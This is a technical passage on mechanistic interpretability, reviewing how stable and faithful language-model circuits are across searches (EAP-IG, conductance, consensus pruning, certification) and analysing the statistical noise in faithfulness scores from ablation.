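The three-edge circuit shows that a circuit can pass the accuracy test without carrying out the published IOI algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' account, information passes through three groups of heads in turn, which takes at least four edges, counting those from the input and to the output. The three-edge circuit may instead use a shortcut, such as a component that lowers each name's logit according to how often the name occurs. That would solve the task without showing how the full model solves it.

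After circuit A is removed, the rest of the model still contains 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, yet its accuracy is about the same as guessing. Either B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or B works only when most of the model's other edges are off. Removing just the shared edges from B would show which is true. If B does need the rest of the model to be off, it is one way that part of the network could do the task, but the intact model could not fall back on it as a second mechanism.

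Punzo and colleagues looked for a fallback circuit in their animacy task by removing the original circuit and running EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001 in all four models. Even when they removed only the 20 most important merged edges, no new circuit had a faithfulness above 0.06. When they instead ablated other sets of 20 edges, from those ranked 21st to 200th, faithfulness was at least 0.58 for every set that they tried.

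This result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, since in both studies the model failed once a good circuit was removed, but the searches answer different questions. Chen and colleagues used training to select edges that could do the task with everything else set to zero. Punzo and colleagues used corrupted activations and edge rankings from EAP-IG, which is less suited to finding an unusual combination of edges. They acknowledge that another search objective, or a much larger set of edges, might reveal a backup circuit.

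Circuits with different edges can thus have equal scores for several reasons. Their differences may lie in minor edges near the cut-off, the model may have interchangeable routes, the measure may be too coarse, or the circuits may be too small to affect the output. To tell these apart, a researcher can score both circuits on held-out prompts with a continuous measure such as the logit difference, then score the edges they share and the empty circuit:

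- If the shared edges score nearly as well as either circuit, the disagreement concerns minor edges. This was the pattern in the word-frequency study.
- If the shared edges score poorly but both circuits score well, interchangeable routes become more plausible.
- If the empty circuit scores about as well as both, neither has explained anything.

The results for individual prompts are worth comparing too, because two circuits with the same average may fail on different prompts.

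### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good standard?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average pairwise Jaccard index, with 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means two circuits share 89% of their edges. In their own bootstrap experiment, only one of the eight combinations, the agreement circuit with a single edge, reaches 0.8.

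One hundred bootstrap samples are enough to estimate the average pairwise index precisely. The standard error is at most √(2/100), or 14%, of the standard deviation of the pairwise indices. For IOI on Llama, the most variable case, that is at most 0.05, compared with 0.10 for 20 samples. EAP-IG also needs little extra compute if the search averages scores over prompts, because the researcher can save every edge's score on every prompt and recalculate the averages for each bootstrap sample without scoring the edges again. For GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, that means storing about 16 million numbers. Methods that learn which edges to keep, or remove edges one at a time, need 100 full searches.

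A single threshold of 0.8 is harder to justify, because the index depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of the model's edges have an expected index of about 0.03, while two that each contain 90% have an expected index of about 0.82 and would typically pass by chance. The average can also hide distinct solutions. If half the searches return one circuit and half return another, and the two circuits have an index of 0.6, the average is about 0.8. This is realistic, since Méloux and colleagues found several peaks in the distribution of overlaps for GPT-2 small. A histogram of the pairwise indices would show such peaks.

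The bar also leaves out performance. Llama's agreement circuits have an average index of 0.80 across new datasets but change 77% of the model's predictions. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the circuit error's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, but this makes good circuits look unstable. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits had an average error of 1% under paraphrasing, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so their coefficient is 0.40. Llama's agreement circuits had an error of 80% under the bootstrap, but their coefficient is 0.04. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately is clearer.

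Each circuit was also scored on the prompts used to find it, so the spread in error combines changes in the circuit with changes in the test set. Scoring all 100 circuits on one held-out test set would isolate the variation due to the search. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sampling error for a single circuit is 2.1 points. The uncertainty in one fixed circuit's faithfulness is then 2.1 points. The uncertainty in the faithfulness this search typically achieves includes both sources, so it is √(3² + 2.1²), or about 3.7 points.

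Whether low overlap matters depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that some circuit with 5% of the edges can reproduce the behaviour, steady scores on held-out prompts are enough, even with an index of 0.5. If the claim is about particular edges, those edges have to recur across searches. The share of searches that select each edge is then more useful than any average, because a circuit with an index of 0.6 may still contain a few edges that every search finds.

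## Search methods that give more stable circuits

When repeated searches return different edges, a researcher can report how often each edge recurs or change the search so that edges recur more often. Four recent methods change the search. One scores each edge more accurately, and the other three repeat part of the search and keep only the edges that appear consistently.

### Conductance instead of integrated gradients

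EAP-IG moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps. At each step it records the gradient, which is how fast the output measure changes with the edge's activation. Write a(k) for one number in that activation after k steps, and g(k) for its gradient. The integrated-gradients score is the total change in the activation times the average gradient:

(a(K) − a(0)) · (g(0) + g(1) + … + g(K−1)) / K

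Wu and colleagues replace this score with conductance and call the resulting method CEAP:

(a(1) − a(0)) · g(0) + (a(2) − a(1)) · g(1) + … + (a(K) − a(K−1)) · g(K−1)

An edge's score is the sum over all the numbers in its activation. Integrated gradients weights every step equally, even though the activation in a nonlinear network may barely change in one step and jump in the next. Conductance weights each step's gradient by how much the activation changed during that step.

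The example below simplifies one from Wu and colleagues' proof. The output is the sum of what two branches contribute, and the input moves in three steps.

| Branch | Changes in activation | Gradients | Effect on output | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.3 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 |

Branch A's activation changes most while it has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients counts that change and ranks A above B, although freezing B at its corrupted value would change the output by 3 units and freezing A would change it by only 2. Conductance correctly ranks B above A. Wu and colleagues call this property additive order preservation. When an output is a sum of separate branches, the branch that matters more when frozen gets the larger absolute score. They prove that conductance always has this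 property and that integrated gradients does not.

A real model does more than add up branches, but Wu and colleagues argue that the additive case is still relevant because components read from a running sum, and any smooth function is approximately additive for small changes. A bigger limitation is that the proof covers only the ranking of edges on a single prompt. Scores could be exact on every prompt and still vary just as much between prompts, so whether CEAP gives more stable circuits has to be tested.

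For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The paper reports the results as curves over a range of circuit sizes, with no summary number, so the size of the typical improvement is hard to judge.

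Faithfulness did not consistently improve. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached low unfaithfulness with smaller circuits for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues attribute this to both methods scoring edges while the whole model is running. Ablating the edges outside the circuit makes the remaining activations follow a different path from the one the scores describe, and the resulting error can outweigh the gain from better scoring.

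CEAP also leaves the differences between templates unchanged. Wu and colleagues used it to find circuits for single prompts in 12 small transformers trained on code, ten of them with sparse weights. The tasks were to close a string with the right quotation mark and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index between 0.21 and 0.45, although the average unfaithfulness was never above 0.032. Better scoring can't make two circuits agree if the model uses different edges for the two prompts.

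### Dropping edges whose sign is unstable

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that the scores of some edges change sign when the data are resampled, which leaves it unclear whether those edges help or hurt performance on the task. Across ten samples, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small had both positive and negative scores on IOI, excluding edges whose average score was near zero. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple multiple-choice questions, the share was 6.5%.

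They remove such edges before building the circuit:

1. Draw ten bootstrap samples of the discovery set, each as large as the original.
2. Run EAP-IG on each sample, which gives ten scores for every edge.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation (sd) of the ten scores, and form the interval mean ± 1.96 · sd / √10.
4. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or the negative side, and use the mean as its score.

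Dividing by √10 is a mistake if the aim is a 95% interval for the edge's importance. The standard deviation of the ten bootstrap scores already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √10 gives the uncertainty in the mean of those scores, which shrinks towards zero with more resamples of the same prompts.

If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the undivided interval is ±0.039. With the division, it is ±0.012 for 10 bootstrap samples and ±0.004 for 100, although the researcher has collected no new data. An edge with a mean of 0.02 is only one standard error from zero, so its sign is uncertain, but it passes the filter with either divided interval. If the threshold is zero, an edge with no true effect passes more than half the time with 10 samples and about 85% of the time with 100. A correct 95% interval would let it through about 5% of the time. Leaving out the division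 fixes the problem, and extra bootstrap samples then estimate the standard error more reliably without narrowing the interval.

The flaw also makes it harder to choose how many samples to draw. Nikankin and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 15 samples and found no consistent trend across models and tasks. But each increase makes the filter more lenient. An edge has to be at least 0.88 standard errors from zero to pass with 5 samples and only 0.51 with 15.

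The effect on faithfulness depends on which of the benchmark's two measures the researcher uses, the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better) or the distance from 1 (lower is better). The searches rank edges by signed score for the area and by absolute score for the distance. These are the validation results without and with the filter:

| Task and model | Area under the curve | Distance from 1 |
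|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.93 → 3.19 | 0.041 → 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.26 → 2.62 | 0.025 → 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 5.44 → 5.61 | 0.056 → 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.24 → 1.25 | 0.140 → 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.82 → 1.91 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 1.92 → 1.98 | 0.042 → 0.049 |

The filter raised the area in all six cases, but a larger area does not always mean a closer match to the model, because a perfect match has an area of 1. An area of 3.19 means that the circuits' logit differences were about three times the model's, averaged over circuit sizes. The filter moved the area further from 1 in four of the six cases, and Qwen's distance from 1 on IOI grew more than tenfold.

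The shared task lists the filter only in combination with two other changes, a minimum share of positive edges and the use of integer linear programming to choose all the edges together instead of one at a time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that this combination was closer to the model than standard EAP-IG on three of nine private tests, equal on three and further away on three. Its worst result was for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple choice, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The combination had the larger area on seven of the nine tests.

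The organisers suggest that removing unstable edges may have made the circuits behave more like the model. The validation results give little support for this, and Nikankin and colleagues left the filter out of the version they recommended for matching the model.

They also didn't measure whether repeated searches return more similar circuits. The filter may not help much, because most of the instability described in the last section comes from edges near the cut-off. In the five-edge example there, edges C and D had positive scores on every prompt but swapped places when the prompts were resampled. Both would pass the filter, and the search would still have to choose between them.

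### Keeping edges that survive every setting

The methods above deal with error in the scores, but a circuit also depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) addresses this for attribution graphs, which describe a model's computation on one prompt. The nodes are mostly learned features that stand in for the model's MLPs, and the edges are the nodes' direct effects on one another. Researchers usually prune the graph with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges, each set as the share of total influence to keep.

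CIRCUS prunes the same graph with several pairs of thresholds and records the share of pairs under which each edge survives. Edges that survive under every pair form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls an edge contingent if it survives under at least half of the pairs but not all of them, and treats edges that survive under fewer than half as noise.

The settings must not be nested. If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the edges that survive them all are the strictest setting's circuit, and the other settings add nothing. Parekh avoids this by raising one threshold while lowering the other. Thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keep few nodes but most of the connections between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 keep more nodes but fewer of their connections.

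Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts, 50 with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B. Across nine threshold settings, pairs of circuits for the same prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama, so the circuit found depends heavily on the thresholds. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the settings' circuits, and reportedly retained 81% of the graph's influence on Gemma and 89% on Llama.

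These percentages are hard to interpret. The published formula defines retained influence as the circuit's share of the total absolute edge weight. Under that formula, a random fortieth of the union's edges would hold about a fortieth of its weight, far less than the consensus holds. Yet the consensus scored higher than random selections of the same size on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts with five settings, and on 37 with nine. The reported percentages must therefore measure something other than the share defined in the formula.

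An intervention on 20 prompts gives better evidence. Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the model's output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 logits, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Copying all the nodes in the union gave a shift of 34.2 logits, so the consensus nodes achieved 57% of that. The consensus nodes clearly matter, but the shift isn't a faithfulness score because the test doesn't measure how well they work when everything else is ablated.

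The consensus is also usually not the best circuit available. On 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts, at least one single setting retained more influence. But a researcher would not know in advance which setting that was. The consensus doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, and it takes only 5.5% more time than computing the graph.

CIRCUS does not address variation between prompts, because it starts from one prompt's graph. The idea could carry over to a circuit found on a whole dataset, but not by varying the number of edges alone. The top 2% of edges by score all belong to the top 5%, so the smaller circuit would always sit inside the larger one. The researcher would have to vary something that reorders the edges, such as the scoring formula or the replacement activations. The consensus may then be tiny, since two of the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found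 with different settings shared only one edge.

### Certifying edges by deleting examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the discovery set won't change the circuit. Their method works with any search that returns a list of components or edges:

1. Delete each example from the discovery set with probability p, independently of the others.
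2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search includes each edge.
4. Certify an edge as part of the circuit if the counts show that its probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Certify it as outside the circuit if its probability of exclusion exceeds τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out.

A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any wrong certificate below 0.1%. The 1,000 repetitions take little compute because they reuse saved scores for each example. For an image network, the whole procedure took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single search.

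The guarantee covers r edits to the discovery set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. A random subset leaves out all r edited examples with probability pʳ, and the search then receives the same data as before. The edits can therefore change an edge's inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. If the probability was above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

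r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. With p = 0.99 and the same threshold, it is 59.

Anani and colleagues state that every certified decision, and therefore the circuit, stays the same after up to r edits. Their proof shows only that most random subsets would still give the same decision. In the example with r = 1, a single edit could lower an edge's inclusion probability from 0.96 to 0.56. The search would still include the edge for most subsets, but a new certification would abstain, and the edge would drop out of the circuit.

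Even the full claim would not cover a new sample of prompts. Replacing all 100 prompts in a discovery set takes up to 100 edits, more than the largest certified r of 59. High values of r also require deleting nearly all the prompts. With 100 prompts and p = 0.99, each search runs on one prompt on average, and about 37% of the random subsets are empty, so the result partly depends on what the search returns when it has no data. This procedure tends to keep edges that matter on nearly every individual prompt, whereas an ordinary search keeps edges that matter on average.

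Anani and colleagues tested two ResNet image networks, a vision transformer and GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG as the search for GPT-2. Each image circuit represents one class, such as "African crocodile". The image searches ranked the network's feature channels using 50 images of each of 100 classes. To test an image circuit, the researchers set all channels outside it to zero. They measured accuracy, the share of examples answered correctly, and reported the best result over all circuit sizes. The table gives the results for ResNet-101 and GPT-2 small. Size is the share of channels or edges in the circuit, and each arrow runs from the ordinary search's result to the certified search's.

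| Test data | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the source of the discovery images | 78% | 83% → 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A, images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% → 94% | 40% → 34% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% → 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 57% | 72% → 92% | 70% → 42% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the known classes | 81% | 93% → 98% | 70% → 42% |
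| IOI, new prompts of the same kind | 100% | 100% → 100% | 30% → 13% |
| IOI with distracting text | 98% | 99% → 100% | 80% → 49% |
| Harder IOI with distracting text | 79% | 85% → 91% | 30% → 30% |
| Greater-than with distracting text | 100% | 100% → 100% | 4.0% → 0.8% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits generalise better to data unlike the discovery set, but the image results don't show that the circuits are more faithful. On ImageNet-A, the full network classifies 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits do something very different from the network. Each circuit's test images also come from its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. Keeping only the channels that respond to crocodiles pushes the network towards that answer. On ImageNet-O, none of the images shows an object from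 the known classes, so a score of 98% can't mean that the circuit recognises the class. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of its accuracy comes from a bias towards its own class.

The language results are more modest. The certified circuits for IOI and greater-than are much smaller at the same or slightly higher accuracy, which makes them easier to read. The largest gain in accuracy, from 85% to 91%, is a net difference of six prompts in 100. Anani and colleagues report the best of nine combinations of p and τ for each test, which favors the certified circuits. These figures are accuracies, not faithfulness scores.

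The evidence on stability is mixed too. Forty certifications of the same image sets, each with different random deletions, gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.97. This only shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough for certification to give nearly the same circuit each time, since an ordinary search on fixed data has no randomness and would always return the same circuit. A more relevant test was to repeat the search on the other image collections. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the original ImageNet circuits than ordinary ones did, although results on ImageNet-O varied widely for both. On the vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 points.

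### Choosing a remedy

CEAP is the easiest method to adopt when circuits change with each new sample of prompts. It needs about as much computation as EAP-IG, and there is direct evidence that its overlap is equal or better. Certification suits a researcher who worries that a few odd prompts determine the circuit, provided the discovery set is large enough to still work after prompts are deleted. On images, sets of 50 were too small for large values of r, but sets of 1,000 were large enough. If the threshold is arbitrary, a consensus over non-nested settings shows which edges depend on it. The sign filter is useful for finding edges that reliably help performance, once its interval is corrected. All four methods still require a separate search on each template.

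A stable circuit can still be unfaithful because a search can make the same mistake every time. In the two-branch example, suppose every prompt has the values in the table and the circuit has room for one branch. Integrated gradients always selects branch A, so the Jaccard index between repeated searches is 1. The circuit recovers 2 of the model's 5 units, or 40%, while branch B would recover 60%.

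Removing unstable edges can also make a circuit worse. Suppose a task needs one of two interchangeable edges, and the search picks each half the time. Every ordinary circuit contains one of the two and works. A consensus or certified circuit leaves out both because neither is selected consistently, so it fails the same way on every repetition. To detect this, researchers can compare the stable circuit with an ordinary circuit of the same size on held-out prompts. If the stable circuit scores much lower, restoring the excluded edges one at a time, and then in pairs, will show which ones the task needs.

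## How much of the unexplained remainder is noise

A circuit with a faithfulness score of 87% leaves 13 points unexplained. Missing edges may account for all 13, but the score also depends on which prompts the researcher tested, and the test method can raise or lower it. The 13 points are also an average, so the shortfall may be much larger on some prompts than on others. A researcher has to estimate the effects of the prompt choice and test method before working out how much computation the circuit lacks.

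None of the circuit studies discussed so far divides the remainder this way. The procedure and worked figures in this section are the author's own and use standard variance formulas.

### Thirteen points, give or take eight

In the running example, 200 prompts from 20 templates gave a score of 87% with a standard error of 4.1 points. The remaining 13 points have the same standard error, which puts them 3.2 standard errors from zero, so an unlucky choice of prompts is unlikely to explain all of the remainder. But its 95% interval is wide, and the circuit could be missing anywhere from about 5% to 21% of the behaviour.

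The best estimate of the remainder is still 13 points, because sampling error is as likely to have shrunk it as to have enlarged it. Subtracting the 4.1 points and calling the other 8.9 real would be a mistake.

The model's average logit difference is 4, so 13 points correspond to an average gap of 0.52 logits between the model and the circuit. The gaps on individual prompts vary around this average about as much as the residuals in the earlier calculation, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 logits (a variance of 1.44).

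### Repeating the draw

When resample ablation uses one randomly drawn corrupted prompt for each clean prompt, a large gap on some prompt can arise because the circuit does badly on that prompt whatever the replacement activations are, or because that particular corrupted prompt was unusually disruptive. A single run isn't enough to tell which.

The remedy is to keep the same 200 clean prompts, draw a new corrupted partner for each, and run the circuit again. The gap on prompt i in run k is

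gap = average gap + p(i) + e(i, k)

where p(i) belongs to the prompt and stays the same in every run, and e(i, k) changes with the draw. If the draws are independent, only p can make the gaps in two runs rise and fall together, so

correlation between runs = var(p) / (var(p) + var(e))

With a total variance of 1.44 and a correlation of 0.6, about 0.86 of the variance is reproducible and 0.58 comes from the draw. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.50 to 0.68 for 200 independent prompts, and wider if the prompts share templates. The calculation should use gaps in logits, because a few prompts with near-zero denominators would dominate a correlation between ratios.

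Repeating the draw matters most when the researcher is looking for prompts on which the circuit fails. If the gaps are normally distributed, the circuit falls more than 2 logits short on about 11% of prompts in a single run, but the reproducible gap is that large on only about 6%. Nearly half of the apparent failures therefore come from the draw.

Published spreads contain different amounts of this noise. Miller and colleagues found an interquartile range of up to 50 points using mean ablation, so separate draws for each prompt can't explain it. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each edge exactly, but the result still depends on the corrupted partner. They used one partner per prompt, so the wide spread they found mixes differences between prompts with differences between partners.

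### Split-half reliability and noise ceilings

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts the activity of a neuron. The neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model of its average response would mispredict single trials. The standard solution is to show every image several times, split the trials into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. This correlation is the split-half reliability. If it is r, the reliability of the average over all the trials is

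2r / (1 + r)

which is higher because the full set contains twice as many trials.

Reliability sets a noise ceiling, the best result any model could achieve on the data. If the reliability is 0.6, no model can be expected to explain more than 60% of the variance or to have a correlation with the data above √0.6, or about 0.77. A model that explains 45% of the variance has then explained three quarters of the explainable variance.

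For circuits, the clean prompts take the place of the images and the draws take the place of the trials. With ten draws per prompt, the researcher averages each prompt's gaps over five draws and over the other five, then correlates the two sets of averages across prompts. A single-draw correlation of 0.6 implies a split-half correlation of 0.88 and a reliability of 0.94 for the average of all ten draws.

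The ceiling is useful for judging explanations of why some prompts do worse than others. In the example, only 60% of the variance in the gaps from one draw is reproducible. Templates account for 30% of the variance, which is half of what any property of the prompts could explain.

The analogy is imperfect because the researcher introduces the variation in a circuit test by choosing the replacement prompt, while a neuroscientist can't choose what the neuron will do on the next trial. Drawing more replacement prompts reduces this variation and takes little compute.

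### More draws or more templates

In tests of language models, the questions correspond to the clean prompts, and repeated answers to the same question correspond to the draws. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the variance between answers to the same question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025; not the Wang of "Wang and colleagues") compared pairs of models on the same test and found that this variance was usually larger than the variance between questions, so averaging helped a great deal. On the programming test HumanEval, averaging reduced the standard error of a typical difference between two models from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

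Repeated draws would help much less in the circuit example. Templates account for 0.43 of the total variance of 1.44, and if the draws are independent across prompts, that 0.43 is all reproducible. Another 0.43 lies between prompts from the same template, and the remaining 0.58 comes from the draw. Each part shrinks at a different rate:

| Source | Variance of the gaps | Averaged over | Variance of the average gap | Share |
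|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.43 | 20 templates | 0.0216 | 81% |
| Prompts within a template | 0.43 | 200 prompts | 0.0022 | 8% |
| Draw | 0.58 | 200 draws | 0.0029 | 11% |

The sum is 0.0266. Its square root is 0.163 logits, or 4.1 points, so the earlier standard error already includes variation from the draw. Using ten draws per prompt would reduce that error only to 3.9 points, while doubling the number of templates would reduce it to 2.9.

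Evan Miller recommends repeating each question only until the variance between answers is small compared with the variance between questions. With K answers per question, the variance between answers shrinks to 1/K of its original size. He also warns against treating repeated answers as independent. With ten draws on 200 prompts, the simple formula would then use 2,000 results and give a standard error of 0.7 points. The opposite mistake is to measure uncertainty only by repeating the draw on the same prompts. The scores would then vary by about 1.3 points, because the prompts and templates never change.

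Under mean ablation, the draw is the choice of reference set, and more prompts from the same templates don't reduce its error.

The variance between templates is sampling error only if the templates are interchangeable examples of one task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states this assumption when it divides the variance of model evaluations among test items, prompt wordings and their interactions. It requires all the wordings to measure the same thing, with the task, inserted content, answer format and scoring held constant. Circuit templates can nominally meet these conditions even when the model uses different edges for them, as it did for some of the dataset variants.

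### How random replacements raise the loss

Random variation from the draw tends to cancel when the researcher averages logit differences. It doesn't cancel in a score based on loss.

Take a choice between two names in which the model's logit difference is always 2. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right name, is

ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 nats

Suppose the model's logit difference is always 2, which gives a loss of 0.127 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Suppose the circuit has the same average, but noise either adds or subtracts 1 logit on each draw, with equal probability. Its loss is 0.049 at a logit difference of 3 and 0.313 at a logit difference of 1, for an average of 0.181. Subtracting 1 logit raises the loss by more than adding 1 logit lowers it, so the circuit has a higher loss than the model even though their average logit differences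 are the same.

If the variation is normally distributed with standard deviation s, then

extra loss ≈ ½ · s² · p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the right name, here 0.88. With s = 1 this gives 0.053 nats, and an exact calculation gives 0.056. Guessing between the two names has a loss of 0.693, so the distance from guessing to the full model is 0.566. The extra loss is therefore worth 9 points of remainder by the approximation and 10 by the exact figure.

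Averaging over several draws helps only if the researcher averages the logits before calculating the loss:

| Draws per prompt | Remainder if losses are averaged | Remainder if logits are averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 4 | 9.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 9.9 points | 0.9 points |

In the 200-prompt example, the model's average logit difference is 4, the circuit's is 3.48, and the draw has a variance of 0.58. For a two-way choice with exactly these values, the shortfall of 0.52 logits leaves a loss-based remainder of 1.8 points, and the draw adds another 1.4. Averaging the logits before computing the loss would remove the draw's share, which is more than 40% of the 3.2-point total. That total is far below the 13 points measured on the logit difference, because the loss barely changes once the answer's probability is high.

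### Whether to call it noise

The variation comes from the omitted edges. If they had no influence on the answer, replacing their activations with those from another prompt would change nothing, and the correlation between runs would be 1. A variance of 0.58 means the omitted edges can move the logit difference by about 0.76 logits in a typical draw.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is the circuit's contribution plus a contribution b from the omitted edges, and b varies between prompts with variance v. Ablation replaces the prompt's original b with that of another prompt drawn at random, so the gap between the circuit's and the full model's logit differences is the new b minus the original, with variance 2v. A second draw changes only the new b, so the correlation between runs is 0.5. Averaging over many draws removes the variation from the new b but leaves the variation from the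 original.

If this model holds in the example, 0.58 of the reproducible 0.86 is the counterpart of the 0.58 from the draw. That leaves only 0.29 to explain in another way, such as by interactions between the circuit and the omitted edges. The model assumes that b varies as much on corrupted prompts as on clean ones, which a researcher would have to check.

*Causal scrubbing* deliberately leaves the variation in the score. It replaces activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs, usually takes the loss as the behaviour to explain, and averages it over many runs. This resampling keeps the usual spread of a component's activations, which the method's developers argue a model may depend on even if the value on a particular input carries no relevant information.

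On this view, the extra loss is evidence against the hypothesis, because the full model is subject to the same variation. Suppose the omitted edges add variation of 1 logit that is unrelated to the right answer. The full model's loss is then 0.183 instead of 0.127, and replacing one random contribution with another leaves the expected loss unchanged. The loss rises by 0.056 only if the original contributions were coordinated with the rest of the computation, for example by keeping the logit difference steady at 2, and a hypothesis that omits this coordination is incomplete.

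This defence applies to the average loss on the right answers, but not to measures that compare the circuit with the model prompt by prompt, such as the absolute gap or the KL divergence, because an unrelated random contribution increases those too.

*Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that resampling can also make a false hypothesis look better. If two contributions each have a variance of 1 and are perfectly correlated, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from different inputs reduces this to 2 and can lower the loss, even though the hypothesis missed their correlation.

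The resulting percentages are hard to interpret. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance. A more specific hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%, in a test that used activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The lower figure could come from one serious error or from many small disturbances adding up. In a later comment on the post, one of the researchers admitted they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant.

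It makes sense to report both versions of a circuit's score. The score from averaged logits shows how well the circuit does apart from random variation between draws, and the increase when the loss is computed separately for each draw shows how strongly the omitted edges can disturb the circuit. It is reasonable to call that increase noise in a claim about the average logit difference, but not in a claim that the omitted edges don't matter.

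### Replacement activations that mislead the model

Replacement activations can also shift the average score, and taking more draws does not correct that shift. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation does damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt, and only this kind of damage shows that the component was doing something useful. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaves it with contradictory signals.

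To reduce spoofing, they replace each component's activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average activation. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it might take, and the best constant is at least as good as that average.

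On IOI in GPT-2 small, they ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time and compared the loss from the best constant with the loss from other replacements. For the median component it was:

- 11% of the loss from zeros
- 18% of the loss from a random IOI prompt's activation
- 33% of the loss from the average over IOI prompts
- 89% of the loss from a paired prompt with different names

Most of the damage from the first three replacements was therefore avoidable. The paired prompt came much closer to the best constant, which supports the usual practice of pairing each clean prompt with a corrupted one.

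The difference was larger for whole circuits. The best 1,000-edge circuits found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those found with paired prompts, 62% less than those found with averages and 88% less than those found with random IOI prompts. Li and Janson searched for circuits separately under each method, so these percentages reflect different circuits as well as different replacements.

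Li and Janson also scored the published IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the published one, while under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less. They argue that the published circuit probably contains the important components, and that spoofing by the omitted ones makes it look worse than it is.

This is plausible, but the fitted constants may also make a circuit look more faithful than it is. Because they are chosen to minimise the loss, they can compensate for an average error elsewhere in the circuit, such as general overconfidence. In that case, the reduction in loss is an upper estimate of the damage from spoofing. The researcher should fit the constants on separate prompts, since they could otherwise adapt to the test set. The percentages refer to KL divergence, so they can't be applied directly to the 13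 points, which are a share of the logit difference.

Other tests are biased in the circuit's favor. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run lets the clean signal travel through edges outside the circuit. This makes the unexplained remainder look smaller than it is.

### Selection optimism

The way a researcher chooses the circuit may also make the remainder too small. Rai and colleagues say that researchers commonly take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally at least 80% faithfulness, on the held-out test set. Because the test set helps to choose the circuit, the score tends to be too high through selection optimism, much as it would if the researcher had picked the best-scoring of many circuits.

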